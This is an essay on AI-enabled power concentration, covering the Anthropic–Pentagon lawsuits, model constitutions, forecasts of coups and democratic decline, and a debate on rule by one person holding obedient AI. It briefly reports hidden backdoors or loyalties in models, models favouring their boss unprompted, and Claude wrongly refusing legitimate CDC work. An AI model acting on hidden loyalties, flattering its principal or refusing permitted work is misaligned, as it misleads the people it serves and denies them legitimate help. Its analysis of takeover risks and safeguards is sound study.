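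Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures within 17 days and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it in public. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an official there. Two days after writing it, Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but ruled that it could not impose such broad penalties.

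The federal appeals court in Washington, by contrast, sided with the Pentagon in the case before it. In April it refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, after weighing financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing military technology during a war. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority considered weighing the risks of a new technology to be part of Hegseth's job. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May, as Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*.

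On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

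The case was continuing as of November. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin ruled against the much wider bans that Trump and Hegseth announced.

### Can a company check a government?

Anthropic could refuse to sell, but it had little power over AI that it had already delivered. Its restrictions were only promises in a contract. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it might never have found out if officials had broken the agreement. It also could not change a model or switch it off after delivery.

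Refusing to sell achieves little if a competitor will agree. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Anthropic's main advantage was the quality of its models. Michael kept negotiating after the Pentagon had declared the company a risk. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

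The penalties could deter other companies. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by at least half, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. A smaller company, or one that depended more on government contracts, might have given in.

Officials were not much of a check either. Within about a week, departments including State, Treasury, and Health and Human Services had started to remove Claude. State Department staff received an internal message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". These human officials were carrying out what a judge later found to be illegal retaliation. Cancelling software is very different from firing on a crowd, so this doesn't show what officials would do in a coup, but it is a reason not to assume they will resist an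 order just because it may be illegal.

The courts had more effect, and Lin's first order came quickly. But eight months after Anthropic sued, it was still unclear whether the Pentagon's exclusion would stand. In a fast AI transition, a decision that slow could come too late.

### Should it?

The government mainly argues on democratic grounds that voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, while nobody elected Amodei. MeriTalk quotes acting Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations if it reserves control over lawful uses of essential technology.

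Michael said Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon call the company for permission whenever it needed an exception. If that is accurate, the Pentagon could have needed a private executive's approval for a military decision during an operation. That would be a dangerous power for a company to have, even if its current leaders used it well.

But refusing to provide a service is different from controlling how the government operates, because the government is still free to look elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledged that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. "Lawful use" can also be a weak limit, because the executive often decides what is lawful before any court does, and the relevant laws may be older than the technology.

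It therefore seems reasonable for a company to refuse to sell AI for purposes it considers dangerous, and for the government to buy from someone else. It is much harder to justify punishing the company by cutting it off from customers who have nothing to do with the military. Neither side is the best authority on whether AI should conduct mass surveillance, and Congress could decide that by law.

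Michael also warned in a memo that a model the Pentagon could not inspect might contain "hidden biases or backdoors", which is close to Forethought's worry about hidden loyalties. The concern deserves to be taken seriously in general, whatever its merits in this case. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had done this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of this type. That concession weakens the case against Anthropic, but it also suggests that the Pentagon has no better guarantee about the models it buys from anyone else.

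### Rules for the models themselves

A model could refuse an illegitimate order even if its supplier had no control over how the government used it. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its general-access Claude models. The constitution asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help with them.

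Claude's constitution absolutely forbids it from helping any person or group try to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. In less extreme cases, Claude is supposed to judge whether the power is legitimate. It should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process such as an election, whether courts or other institutions can hold them accountable, and whether they are acting openly. These rules apply even when the request comes from Anthropic. If Claude is persuaded that helping one group gain enormous power would be good, it should suspect that someone has manipulated it.

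The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, listed uses that OpenAI would not allow, including persecution, mass surveillance and the erosion of participation in civic life. The list covers many of the methods someone might use to take over a democracy, but gives less guidance on how to recognise an illegitimate seizure of power. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, one of which is human agency.

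Both sets of rules depend on the company that trains the model. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude refuse to take part in something seriously wrong, but not deceive its developers or resist retraining. There are good safety reasons for this, since a model with bad values might also resist. But Claude's refusal would be less durable than a soldier's, because a company could retrain the model or replace it with one that obeys, whereas a general cannot retrain an army that refuses to fire.

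The published rules may also not cover the models that matter most. The constitution is for general-access models, but the Pentagon used a separate version called Claude Gov, which had some but not all of the commercial version's protections. A government planning to misuse AI would have good reason to ask for a special version.

Evidence on whether models would follow these rules is limited. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Piedrahita et al., 2025) found that language models generally favour democratic values but view authoritarian leaders more positively when questioned in Mandarin. The study measured what models say about politics, not what they would help someone do. The *Loyalty Capture* trials, in which models favoured their boss without being asked to, tested behaviour more directly but covered only investment advice.

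AI models can also wrongly refuse government requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. A useful test would therefore include both legitimate government work and attempts to abuse power that resemble legitimate work. For example, testers could ask a model to help an official remove election staff, and vary whether the official had a valid reason and whether a court had forbidden the removal.

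### People still do most of the work

All six systems in Sania and colleagues' study depend on people to act on their results. Police officers arrest the protesters that Sfera identifies, and officials in Xinjiang enter reports on their neighbours' religious practices. The American military also says humans make the final decisions when it uses AI in the Iran conflict, according to Fox News. Current tools let the same number of staff watch many more people, but a government that lost its police still could not detain anyone, because AI workforces that could replace them do not yet exist.

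Still, AI can make a ruler's staff less of a check on the ruler well before it replaces them. An analyst who approves a target after 20 seconds could refuse in principle, but has almost no time to find a reason to.

We can't use these cases to estimate how often AI makes a democracy more authoritarian. Sania and colleagues chose systems that were already well documented, often because journalists or auditors had investigated them, so their sample leaves out secret systems and many ordinary ones that nobody thought worth investigating. The Pentagon dispute is a single case involving a company unusually concerned about AI safety, so other suppliers may be less likely to refuse.

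## Forecasts by experts, markets and researchers

Estimates of the probability of a coup, a dictatorship or the end of a democracy range from about 2 percent to about 60 percent, mostly because forecasters are predicting different events. They also disagree about politics and AI.

### Three researchers' estimates

Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent over thirty years. In a July 2025 interview, also available as The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he said that without AI, existing political trends would put the chance of a coup at about 2 percent. Treisman's V-Dem model gives almost the same figure, 2.1 percent over thirty years, so AI accounts for almost all of the difference between Davidson's estimate and the historical record.

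Davidson expected AI to keep improving quickly without effective constraints on AI companies or the president, which he considered the most likely sources of a coup. He declined to give a probability of a coup in the next five years. He said he would see no risk that soon if AI couldn't speed up its own development. Because it might, he could not rule out AI automating AI research within three years, a few people controlling superintelligence a year later, and a takeover a year after that.

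He also expects the danger to pass. If governments and armies adopt AI that obeys the law and reports suspicious orders, a coup could become nearly impossible. Spreading his 10 percent evenly over the thirty years, at about 0.35 percent a year, would therefore be a mistake, because most of the risk would fall within a few years, though nobody knows which ones.

Scott Alexander's figure is larger but covers much more. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), he gives a 20 percent chance that the first AIs humanity can no longer stop will want to eliminate it. If they don't, he gives a 30 percent chance that something else will permanently curtail human potential, so the overall chance of this second outcome is about 24 percent (0.8 × 30 percent). Possible causes include a regime with abhorrent values, an AI with partly wrong values of its own, or a nuclear war or engineered pandemic that happens first.

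Alexander does not say how much of the 24 percent comes from regimes. He also would not count every dictatorship, because he expects most successful AI coups to turn out fairly well. We therefore can't infer from his figure how likely he thinks a democracy is to end.

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5 percent probability that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate depended mostly on whether countries stayed separate. It dropped to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and rose to 25 percent if only one country remained. He wrote long before anyone had AI that could do a soldier's or an official's job.

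### What political scientists expect

Bright Line Watch is an academic group that has surveyed political scientists about American democracy since 2017. For Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), 568 of them estimated in July 2026 what kind of political system the United States would have in 2032. These were their average probabilities:

| System in 2032 | Probability |
|---|---|
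| Free and fair elections, strong checks on those in power | 24% |
| Free and fair elections, moderate checks | 41% |
| Unfair elections, weak checks | 27% |
| Leaders cannot be voted out and face no real checks | 8% |

The last two rows add up to a 35 percent chance that the country will not have free and fair elections in 2032, about fifty times Treisman's ten-year estimate. Much of the gap is a disagreement about the present, since 41 percent of the same experts said that unfair elections and weak checks already described the United States. Only 28 percent consider that description the most likely one for 2032, so on balance these experts expect improvement.

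Their expectations depend heavily on who wins the 2028 presidential election. They rated American democracy at 60 out of 100 in July. For 2032, they expect a rating of 72 if a Democrat wins, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement wins, and 49 if a Republican with his endorsement wins.

The experts may be too pessimistic. Bright Line Watch compared their past forecasts with what happened and found that they had overestimated the chance of bad events. It now adjusts their forecasts of specific events for this bias, but not the 2032 probabilities. Political scientists also lean strongly Democratic. *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* (2026), a post arguing for expert opinion over markets, acknowledges that Democrats outnumber Republicans among them by 8.5 to 1.

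The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were an early test. In September the political scientist Frances Lee had predicted that the president's party would lose ground, as it normally does in midterms. The Democrats won heavily in both chambers of Congress and in governors' races. *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee, 2026) reports that turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in more than a century, and that redrawing electoral districts did not prevent the president's party from losing. Lee said that, if anything, she had not been optimistic enough.

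Michael McFaul, another political scientist, went further the day after the vote, predicting in *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break* (2026) that any attempt by Trump to undermine democratic institutions in the next two years would fail. The election result is good evidence that American elections still work, and it should lower forecasts of a breakdown before 2029. But McFaul is too confident, because Trump still commands the executive branch and Congress cannot directly make him obey a court. The result is also weak evidence of what a later president could do with much stronger AI.

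### Prediction markets and their rules

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays a dollar costs 18 cents, the market is putting the probability at roughly 18 percent. Polymarket uses real money and Manifold uses play money. Metaculus has no trading, and instead combines people's forecasts and scores them for accuracy. On 5 March 2026, according to *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline*, the probabilities for some questions about the United States were:

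| Event | Platform | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Trump seriously attempts a third term | Manifold | 18% |
| Trump keeps executive power past 2028 | Metaculus | 3% |
| Trump wins the 2028 election | Polymarket | 2% |
| The Economist Intelligence Unit stops classing the country as a democracy before 2030 | Metaculus | 17% |
| The country is a liberal democracy at the end of Trump's term | Manifold | 40% |
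| Trump's second term is the end of democracy "as we know it" | Manifold | 23% |

Together, the first two rows suggest that an attempt at a third term would succeed about one time in six. This estimate is rough because the forecasts come from different platforms.

Manifold's question *Will Trump 2.0 be the end of Democracy as we know it?* is narrower than its title suggests. It normally resolves Yes only if there is a serious event, such as Trump ignoring a material order from the Supreme Court, and two major news organisations declare, as organisations, that democracy as Americans know it has ended. It resolves No if Trump dies or leaves office before that happens, so a collapse of American democracy in 2030, after Trump's term ends, would not count.

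Large falls in two of four international democracy ratings can also count. For V-Dem, the score must fall below 0.55, but the rules don't specify which V-Dem index applies. The United States had already fallen to 0.57 on V-Dem's liberal democracy index in 2025.

The Manifold prediction market *Will the United States become a dictatorship by 2100?* resolves to yes if the country meets two of six conditions. One is that presidential term limits are suspended or abolished for any length of time, and another is that the president can pass laws without the consent of Congress. A country could meet both and still hold free elections. In November 2025 the market price implied a 26 percent chance, but only 14 people had traded, and most of them will not live to see the question settled.

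Questions that depend on a published rating are clearer. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, scores countries out of 10 and classes them as democracies only if they score above 6. In October 2025, the Metaculus forecast gave the United States a 25 percent chance of losing its status as a democracy before 2030, while Manifold's *Will the Economist Intelligent Unit stop classifying the United States* had 18 percent for the same event. A difference of seven percentage points on a well-defined question gives some idea of how imprecise these figures are.

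Metaculus' *What will be the Democracy Index of the United States in 2040?* (2020) covers the same rating much further ahead. In February 2025 its 54 forecasters gave a 6.8 percent chance of a score below 5 and a 25 percent chance of one below about 6.4. These forecasts imply a chance of between 6.8 and 25 percent that the United States would not count as a democracy in 2040.

One market can be compared directly with the historical record. Manifold's *Will the United States cease to be "free" before 2030?* depends on Freedom House's ratings for the 2020s, and its price in July 2025 implied a 17 percent chance. Treisman's Freedom House model gives the same event a chance of 0.6 percent a year, or about 3 percent over five years. Traders could consider events in 2025 that his model could not include, but the market had only six traders.

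### Why distant events are badly priced

Suppose a contract costs 5 cents and pays a dollar if democracy ends within four years. A trader who thinks the probability is 1 percent can bet against it for 95 cents and will probably get back a dollar after four years, a gain of about 5 percent. A savings account that paid 4 percent a year would earn 17 percent in the same time. The trader has little reason to bet, so the price stays too high.

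Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found this pattern in more than 500,000 trades on Intrade, an earlier prediction market. More than 100 days before a market closed, prices were off by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points, too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. Polymarket has paid 4 percent a year on some long-term contracts since September 2025, which should reduce the problem. Metaculus doesn't have this problem because its forecasters don't tie up money.

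*Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* cites this research to argue that markets underestimate the danger. But one commenter points out that markets tend to overestimate the chance of low-priced events, so a 3 percent chance that Trump keeps power is more likely to be too high than too low.

The post contrasts a 14-point fall in experts' ratings of American democracy with markets that it says barely moved over five months, but the two periods don't overlap. The ratings fell between November 2024 and April 2025, while the market prices are from October 2025 to March 2026. Between September 2025 and early 2026, experts' ratings rose slightly, from 54 to 57. Some markets also moved a lot. *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks* (2025) recorded the "end of democracy" question at 48 percent in October, so it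 had fallen by 25 points by March. Over the same period, the market probability that the United States would be a liberal democracy at the end of Trump's term fell from 61 to 40 percent. The first drop is good news for democracy and the second is bad news, which is possible because the questions measure different things.

Bright Line Watch and Metaculus run a Democracy Threat Index of 39 detailed questions about events such as mass pardons of the president's allies. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, the index for 2027–2028 fell from 47 percent in late 2025 to 39 percent. The index summarizes many separate risks, so the 39 percent figure is not the probability of a dictatorship. The figure also depends on which threats the designers chose to include.

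Metaculus forecasters gave a 7 percent chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post in 2025 or 2026. A recently retired vice admiral had already filed to run for Congress, which met the question's criteria, and two AI forecasting systems identified this. Across the unresolved questions for 2025–2026, the correlation between the human and AI forecasts was 0.30, largely because the two sets of forecasts differed on whether past events counted. For the 2027–2028 questions, when no relevant events had happened yet, Bright Line Watch found a correlation of 0.88.

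### A simulation that predicts autocracy

The most pessimistic forecast accompanies a simulation published online in 2026. Its author gives a 55 to 65 percent chance of "stable autocracy" within twenty years and considers concentration of power a greater near-term risk than misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The author argues that misalignment would cause a catastrophe only if AI had the wrong goals, was powerful and resisted correction. Power could become concentrated even if AI worked perfectly, as long as its owners' advantage kept growing and politics reacted too slowly.

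In the simulation, AI companies gain power as they increase their technical lead, their market share and the value of the work they automate. The public notices about a year and a half after jobs disappear, and new laws take another two and a half years. Meanwhile, lobbying weakens the laws. The force opposing the companies equals the strength of the laws multiplied by (1 − c), where c is how far the companies have captured the government. If c is close to 1, even strict laws have almost no effect. The chance to intervene ends around 2027, and the companies reach 60 percent of power between 2031 and 2041, depending on how fast AI replaces workers.

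Several of the inputs are weak:

- **AI progress.** The simulation assumes that the length of task AI can do doubles every seven months. METR's latest figure is 3.6 months, so this input is too slow. But nobody has measured how a longer task length translates into political power, and the simulation simply assumes a relationship.
- **Lobbying.** One of its main data points is that OpenAI's lobbying spending grew sevenfold in a year. OpenAI had only recently become a major company, and five more years of such growth would multiply its spending by almost 17,000.
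- **Jobs.** It uses an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that current technology could automate 57 percent of American working hours. That describes what is technically possible, while the simulation needs to know how many people will actually lose their jobs.
- **Competition.** It treats the leading companies as a single bloc, although they compete with each other and with Chinese companies.

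The probability of 55 to 65 percent comes from the author's estimates for four developments that could prevent the outcome, such as energy shortages that slow AI down, and not from the simulation. The author gives each development a 10 to 15 percent chance. If they are independent, the chance that none of them happens is about 59 percent. The forecast is therefore reasonable only if nothing else could prevent autocracy.

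The simulation also can't show that concentration of power is a greater risk than misalignment, because it doesn't model misalignment. It is more useful for illustrating how delays can add up. If laws take effect after the companies have become powerful enough to weaken them, passing more laws may not help.

### Why the forecasts cannot be averaged

| Forecaster | Event | Where | Period | Made | Probability |
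|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AI-enabled coup | United States | Thirty years | July 2025 | About 10% |
| Bright Line Watch experts | Leaders cannot be voted out | United States | In 2032 | July 2026 | 8% |
| Metaculus | Economist Intelligence Unit no longer classes it as a democracy | United States | Before 2030 | March 2026 | 17% |
| Alexander | Permanent loss of human potential, short of extinction | World | No deadline | June 2026 | About 24% |
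| Caplan | Totalitarian government that lasts a thousand years | World | Begins within a thousand years | 2008 | 5% |
| Author of the simulation | Ten or fewer entities irreversibly control over 60% of economic power | World | Twenty years | 2026 | 55–65% |

Averaging works when several people estimate the same thing and make different mistakes. These forecasts are about different events, so their average would not be the probability of any event. For example, the United States could lose its rating as a democracy without a coup, and ten companies could control most of the world economy while every democracy still held fair elections.

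If the risk is spread evenly over time, Davidson's estimate is about 0.35 percent a year and the Metaculus forecast is about 5 percent a year. These rates are still only partly comparable, because the lower rating that Metaculus forecasts is a much less drastic event than the coup that Davidson estimates, and Davidson doesn't think the risk is spread evenly.

The numbers are more useful for checking whether one person's beliefs are consistent. Anyone who accepts both of Davidson's figures should put the chance that American democracy ends within thirty years at about 12 percent, because it could end with or without AI. Their estimate should be higher if they also think elections could gradually stop mattering without a coup.

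### Building an estimate step by step

Breaking the risk into steps makes it easier to see where people disagree. Take the probability that the United States becomes an autocracy, by V-Dem's definition, within thirty years:

P ≈ b + a × t × s

- b is the chance of an ordinary breakdown, without advanced AI.
- a is the chance that AI arrives that can replace the people a ruler needs.
- t is the chance that someone attempts a takeover if such AI exists.
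- s is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

With invented inputs of 2, 60, 30 and 40 percent, the AI part is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 7.2 percent. Adding the remaining 2 percent gives a total of about 9 percent, which negligibly overstates the risk because both could happen. The total is close to Davidson's 10 percent only because of the inputs chosen, so it does not support his estimate.

The next table changes the chances of an attempt and of success and keeps the other inputs the same.

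| | 20% success | 40% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10% attempt** | 3% | 4% | 7% |
| **30% attempt** | 6% | 9% | 16% |
| **60% attempt** | 9% | 16% | 31% |

The historical record supports a 2 percent chance of an ordinary breakdown for a rich, old democracy, but a much higher chance for one in decline. Giving 20 percent weight to the record of declining democracies produced an estimate of about 16 percent over ten years. Using that estimate as the starting point would make the total about 22 percent. The midterms are a reason to give the decline less weight.

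If AI capable enough for a takeover were certain to arrive, the total probability would rise only from 9 to 14 percent. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 50 percent chance by 2034, and 75 percent by 2045, of AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. A takeover might also need robots that can replace soldiers, which could take longer.

The chance of success depends on what counts as success. Bright Line Watch used the same method to estimate the risk that the Justice Department will target a leading opposition politician in 2027 or 2028. If the department announces an investigation or prosecution, the experts put the probability of charges at 79 percent and of a conviction by 2030 at 7 percent. A successful takeover could likewise mean holding the capital for a week or governing for decades.

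Researchers can at least test parts of this input. Davidson suggests having one team try to hide a loyalty in an AI model while another tries to find it. Repeating the exercise under different rules would show which safeguards work.

The evidence is weakest on how likely someone is to try to seize power. Past coup leaders needed supporters, and we can't know how many other people would have tried if they hadn't needed any. With AI, whether anyone tries might also depend on the character of a few presidents and company leaders, some of whom are not yet in office. An attempt could be hard to recognise, because a president who orders an army of obedient robots might say it was for national defence.

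The chance of an attempt also depends on the chance of success, since people are less likely to try something they expect to fail. If better safeguards halved both chances, the AI part of the estimate would fall from 7.2 to 1.8 percent.

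## How one person with unchecked control might rule

The harm from a successful takeover would depend largely on what the new ruler wanted. In 2026, the AI safety writer Seth Herd and the pseudonymous writer cousin_it debated what would happen if powerful AI obeyed only one person or a few, and whether giving such AI to many people would be safer.

The two exchanged opening statements privately. Each then revised their own to make it stronger against the other's, for about ten rounds over a month. They published the final versions when both agreed to stop, although neither had persuaded the other. This process removes arguments that an opponent can easily answer, but it doesn't add much evidence. Herd says that everything he knows about Russian serfdom, one of his historical examples, came from asking AI models.

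Both would prefer that nobody built such AI, or that it followed human morality instead of one person's orders.

### The case that secure power improves people

Herd starts from the premise that nearly everyone wishes others more good than harm. He thinks that powerful people are somewhat worse than average, but that most past rulers did terrible things for reasons a superintelligence would remove.

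Fear was one reason past rulers harmed the people they ruled. Monarchs who lost power often faced death or torture, and so did their families. Another reason was scarcity. Leopold II of Belgium wanted the Congo's rubber, and some of the worst abuse of serfs seems to have come from Russian nobles who faced financial ruin. Rulers also received bad information. A regional Soviet party chief assured Nikita Khrushchev that his own region could triple its meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years.

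A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have nobody to fear and no need for anyone's land or labour. Herd expects that the AI would also give honest advice, and that the ruler could make everyone rich with a single instruction. He believes this security would improve the ruler's character over decades or centuries, so that the ruler could hear criticism without feeling threatened. The ruler would probably end up letting people live as they liked while keeping large resources for personal projects.

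Herd puts the probability of a good or very good outcome under a ruler with unchecked control at 90 to 99 percent. For the people most likely to gain control, he puts the probability of a truly horrible outcome, a permanent catastrophe, at 1 to 10 percent. He calls these guesses unreliable. They leave almost no room for outcomes in between. He thinks a permanently mediocre future is unlikely because the ruler would eventually want something more interesting. But his list of risks includes a ruler who wants an empty universe for solitude, and one who never accepts that some AI systems can suffer.

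In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander argues that a dictator with a completely secure position in a rich world would have no reason to be brutal except sadism, and he thinks most people are not that sadistic. He adds that as humanity spreads to other stars, most people will live too far away for the dictator to reach. This second argument fails if the dictator sends loyal AI with the settlers.

### The case that people without power fare badly

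cousin_it argues that rulers treat people worse when those people have less power. Leopold II was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time, so his character alone cannot explain the difference. This comparison is useful because the ruler is the same in both places, but much else was different. Leopold's power in the Congo made the abuse possible, and rubber made it profitable. We can't tell from this case how he would have behaved if there had been nothing to gain.

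A commenter on *What is malevolence?*, an essay about harmful personality traits, argues that colonialism lasted roughly as long as it benefited the dominant group, and that goodwill or ill will had little to do with it. By that reasoning, people might be safe under a future ruler who had nothing to gain from mistreating them, but in danger if they occupied land or used energy that the ruler wanted for something else.

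cousin_it cites Native Americans as an example of people whose labour a state did not need. Herd replies that the United States wanted their land, whereas a ruler with a superintelligence would have plenty of everything. But a ruler who needs nothing from people also has no practical reason to keep them. cousin_it suggests that such a ruler might create new creatures to replace them, or keep a chosen few and discard the rest.

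One commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thinks it plausible that Hitler would have killed more than 95 percent of humanity if he could easily have replaced anyone with AI. Another replies that once people have met their physical needs, most of what they want involves other people, such as love or admiration, and that AI would be a poor substitute. The first commenter expects AI companions to be more appealing than human ones, and adds that a ruler who wants a reaction from people might settle for fear.

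Even a ruler who wanted to help everyone might impose a religion or ideology on them. cousin_it doubts that a wise AI adviser would prevent this, because rulers prefer advisers who agree with them. As evidence, cousin_it cites the US government's demand not to be restricted by Anthropic's AI. That demand concerned what the Pentagon could use AI for, so it is weak evidence about whether officials want flattery. The *Loyalty Capture* trials are more relevant, because models in them favoured their boss's interests without being told to.

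Herd expects a superintelligence to flatter its ruler only on request, because a system that can't tell truth from flattery wouldn't be very capable. The ruler would then remember having asked for softer answers. But Herd concedes that leaders tend to gather flatterers, and that some might tell their AI to flatter them too. An honest AI adviser would therefore correct a ruler's bad information only if the ruler wanted to hear the truth.

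One commenter argues that comfort does not lead to moral growth, because people often do the hard work of improving themselves when something in their lives feels wrong, and AI could endlessly distract them instead. The commenter imagines a three-year-old who gets anything they ask for and never faces a challenge they didn't request, and suggests that this child would probably not grow into a good adult.

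Herd answers that rulers would not need to change, because the average person's existing values would produce good results if combined with great power and intelligence. His conclusion could therefore hold even if secure power does not improve people, but it would then depend much more on who the ruler was.

### Experiments on power and selfishness

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let some participants decide how to divide money between themselves and their followers. The leaders could earn more by choosing options that left the group as a whole worse off. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders did this more when they had more followers and more freedom to choose. In the second, with 240 participants, honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time.

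The followers had no say in these decisions, so fear of losing power can't explain the leaders' behaviour. That is evidence against Herd's view that insecurity is what corrupts people. It doesn't test his argument about abundance, because the leaders were taking money they could use.

Other research in this field has held up poorly. The review article *On power and its corrupting effects* repeats the claim that standing in a "high-power" pose raises testosterone and tolerance for risk. The best-known study behind that claim had 42 participants. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues tried to replicate it with 200 people in 2015, the poses made participants feel more powerful but did not change their hormones or their willingness to take risks.

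Some experiments find no harmful effect of power. *When those who know do share* tested whether power makes people keep useful information from their group. Only its first experiment, which had a small sample, gave any sign of this. In *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game*, researchers showed people film clips meant to arouse a desire for power, then asked them to divide money between themselves and a girl in need. The effect on their generosity depended on whether the experimenter was watching. An unchecked ruler might want admiration, but no one could impose consequences on them.

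People who hold power may also have been more dishonest than others before they gained it. *Cheating at the Top* (Kim and Guinote, 2021) examined this in five studies with 1,366 participants. In the first, 204 students rolled a die twice in private and received raffle tickets according to the total they reported. Students who described themselves as more forceful and assertive reported higher totals.

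In the second study, researchers asked 179 employees to report the total of five virtual dice rolls, which had been secretly fixed at 12. About 35 percent lied to reach the 14 they needed for a well-paid extra task. Employees with powerful jobs lied more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how dominant the employees were. In two later experiments, different types of power had inconsistent effects. Kim and Guinote conclude that power may attract dishonest people more than it makes people dishonest.

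The second study weakly supports that conclusion. Accounting for dominance reduced the estimated effect of power by only about a sixth, and the effect was just modestly significant to begin with. The experiments also differ greatly from governing. Whether someone lies about a die roll to earn a little money may not predict whether they would order a massacre.

### Who is likely to take power

Althaus and Baumann argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that malevolent people may be more common among political, military and business leaders than in the general population. They define malevolent people as those with very high levels of at least some of four traits: manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Such people often crave power, and anyone unwilling to betray or murder rivals is at a disadvantage in a lawless state.

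Their examples are hard to reconcile with Herd's view. He accepts that some Russian nobles were sadistic but says that, in every historical case he has come across, people in power inflicted suffering mainly for practical reasons. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims. After plotters tried to kill Hitler in 1944, he had their slow deaths filmed and watched the film repeatedly, according to his minister Albert Speer. Fear could explain the executions but not why he enjoyed watching them.

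Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look harder for malevolent traits in leaders who did great harm. They also think extremist ideologies have plausibly mattered much more than leaders' personalities, though malevolent people are more likely to adopt such ideologies.

*What is malevolence?* cites a review of 16 samples, covering 11,497 adults in Western countries, which estimated that 4.5 percent of the general population meet a definition of psychopathy. The rate was 12.9 percent in samples from certain professions, including managers and executives. With a stricter test that relies heavily on criminal behaviour, the rate in the general population was 1.2 percent.

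Psychopathy could be more common among people who seize power than in the general population. If 4.5 percent of people were psychopathic and they were five times as likely as others to seize power, they would make up about 19 percent of those who did. With the stricter figure of 1.2 percent, the share would be about 6 percent. The fivefold difference is hypothetical, and not every psychopathic ruler would produce a horrible outcome. But Herd's estimate of 1 to 10 percent is reliable only if the trait is rare, the selection is weak, or many such rulers would behave tolerably.

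He guesses that fewer than 1 percent of people are sadistic towards most others. But in a survey of more than 37,000 people, almost 17 percent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. The two figures measure different things, since the survey statement was about some people rather than most, and agreeing with a statement is much easier than acting on it. Still, a ruler who wished most of humanity well could hate one group and harm it.

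In *How to make the future better*, a commenter suggests that AI might change this selection, because a takeover with AI might require more technical foresight, less political manoeuvring and less desire to dominate people than past takeovers did. The selection would also depend on how the ruler gained control. An executive who had planned a coup for years would have been selected for different traits than an elected president who acquired loyal AI in office.

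People are bad at recognising malevolent leaders in advance. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Herd recommends putting a lot of effort into the 2028 US presidential election. That would help only if voters could tell which candidates were dangerous.

### Leaders and famines

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested how much individual leaders affect economic growth by studying 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. A failing economy can lead a country to replace its leader, but it had little to do with when these leaders died, so their effect on growth was easier to isolate. Growth changed noticeably after the deaths of autocrats but not after those of democratic leaders.

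This suggests that a ruler's personal qualities matter more, for better or worse, when fewer people can overrule them. Althaus and Baumann name Lee Kuan Yew and Mikhail Gorbachev among leaders who rose through fairly autocratic systems and did some good. One-person control therefore has a wider range of possible outcomes than shared control. In the past, even the worst rulers eventually died, but a ruler whose AI could prevent ageing, or keep enforcing their wishes after death, might never be replaced.

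The economist Amartya Sen observed in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no functioning democracy had ever suffered a famine. cousin_it uses India as an example. A famine in Bengal killed millions in 1943, under British rule, and India has had no famine on that scale since independence. In China, the famine that began in 1958 killed tens of millions.

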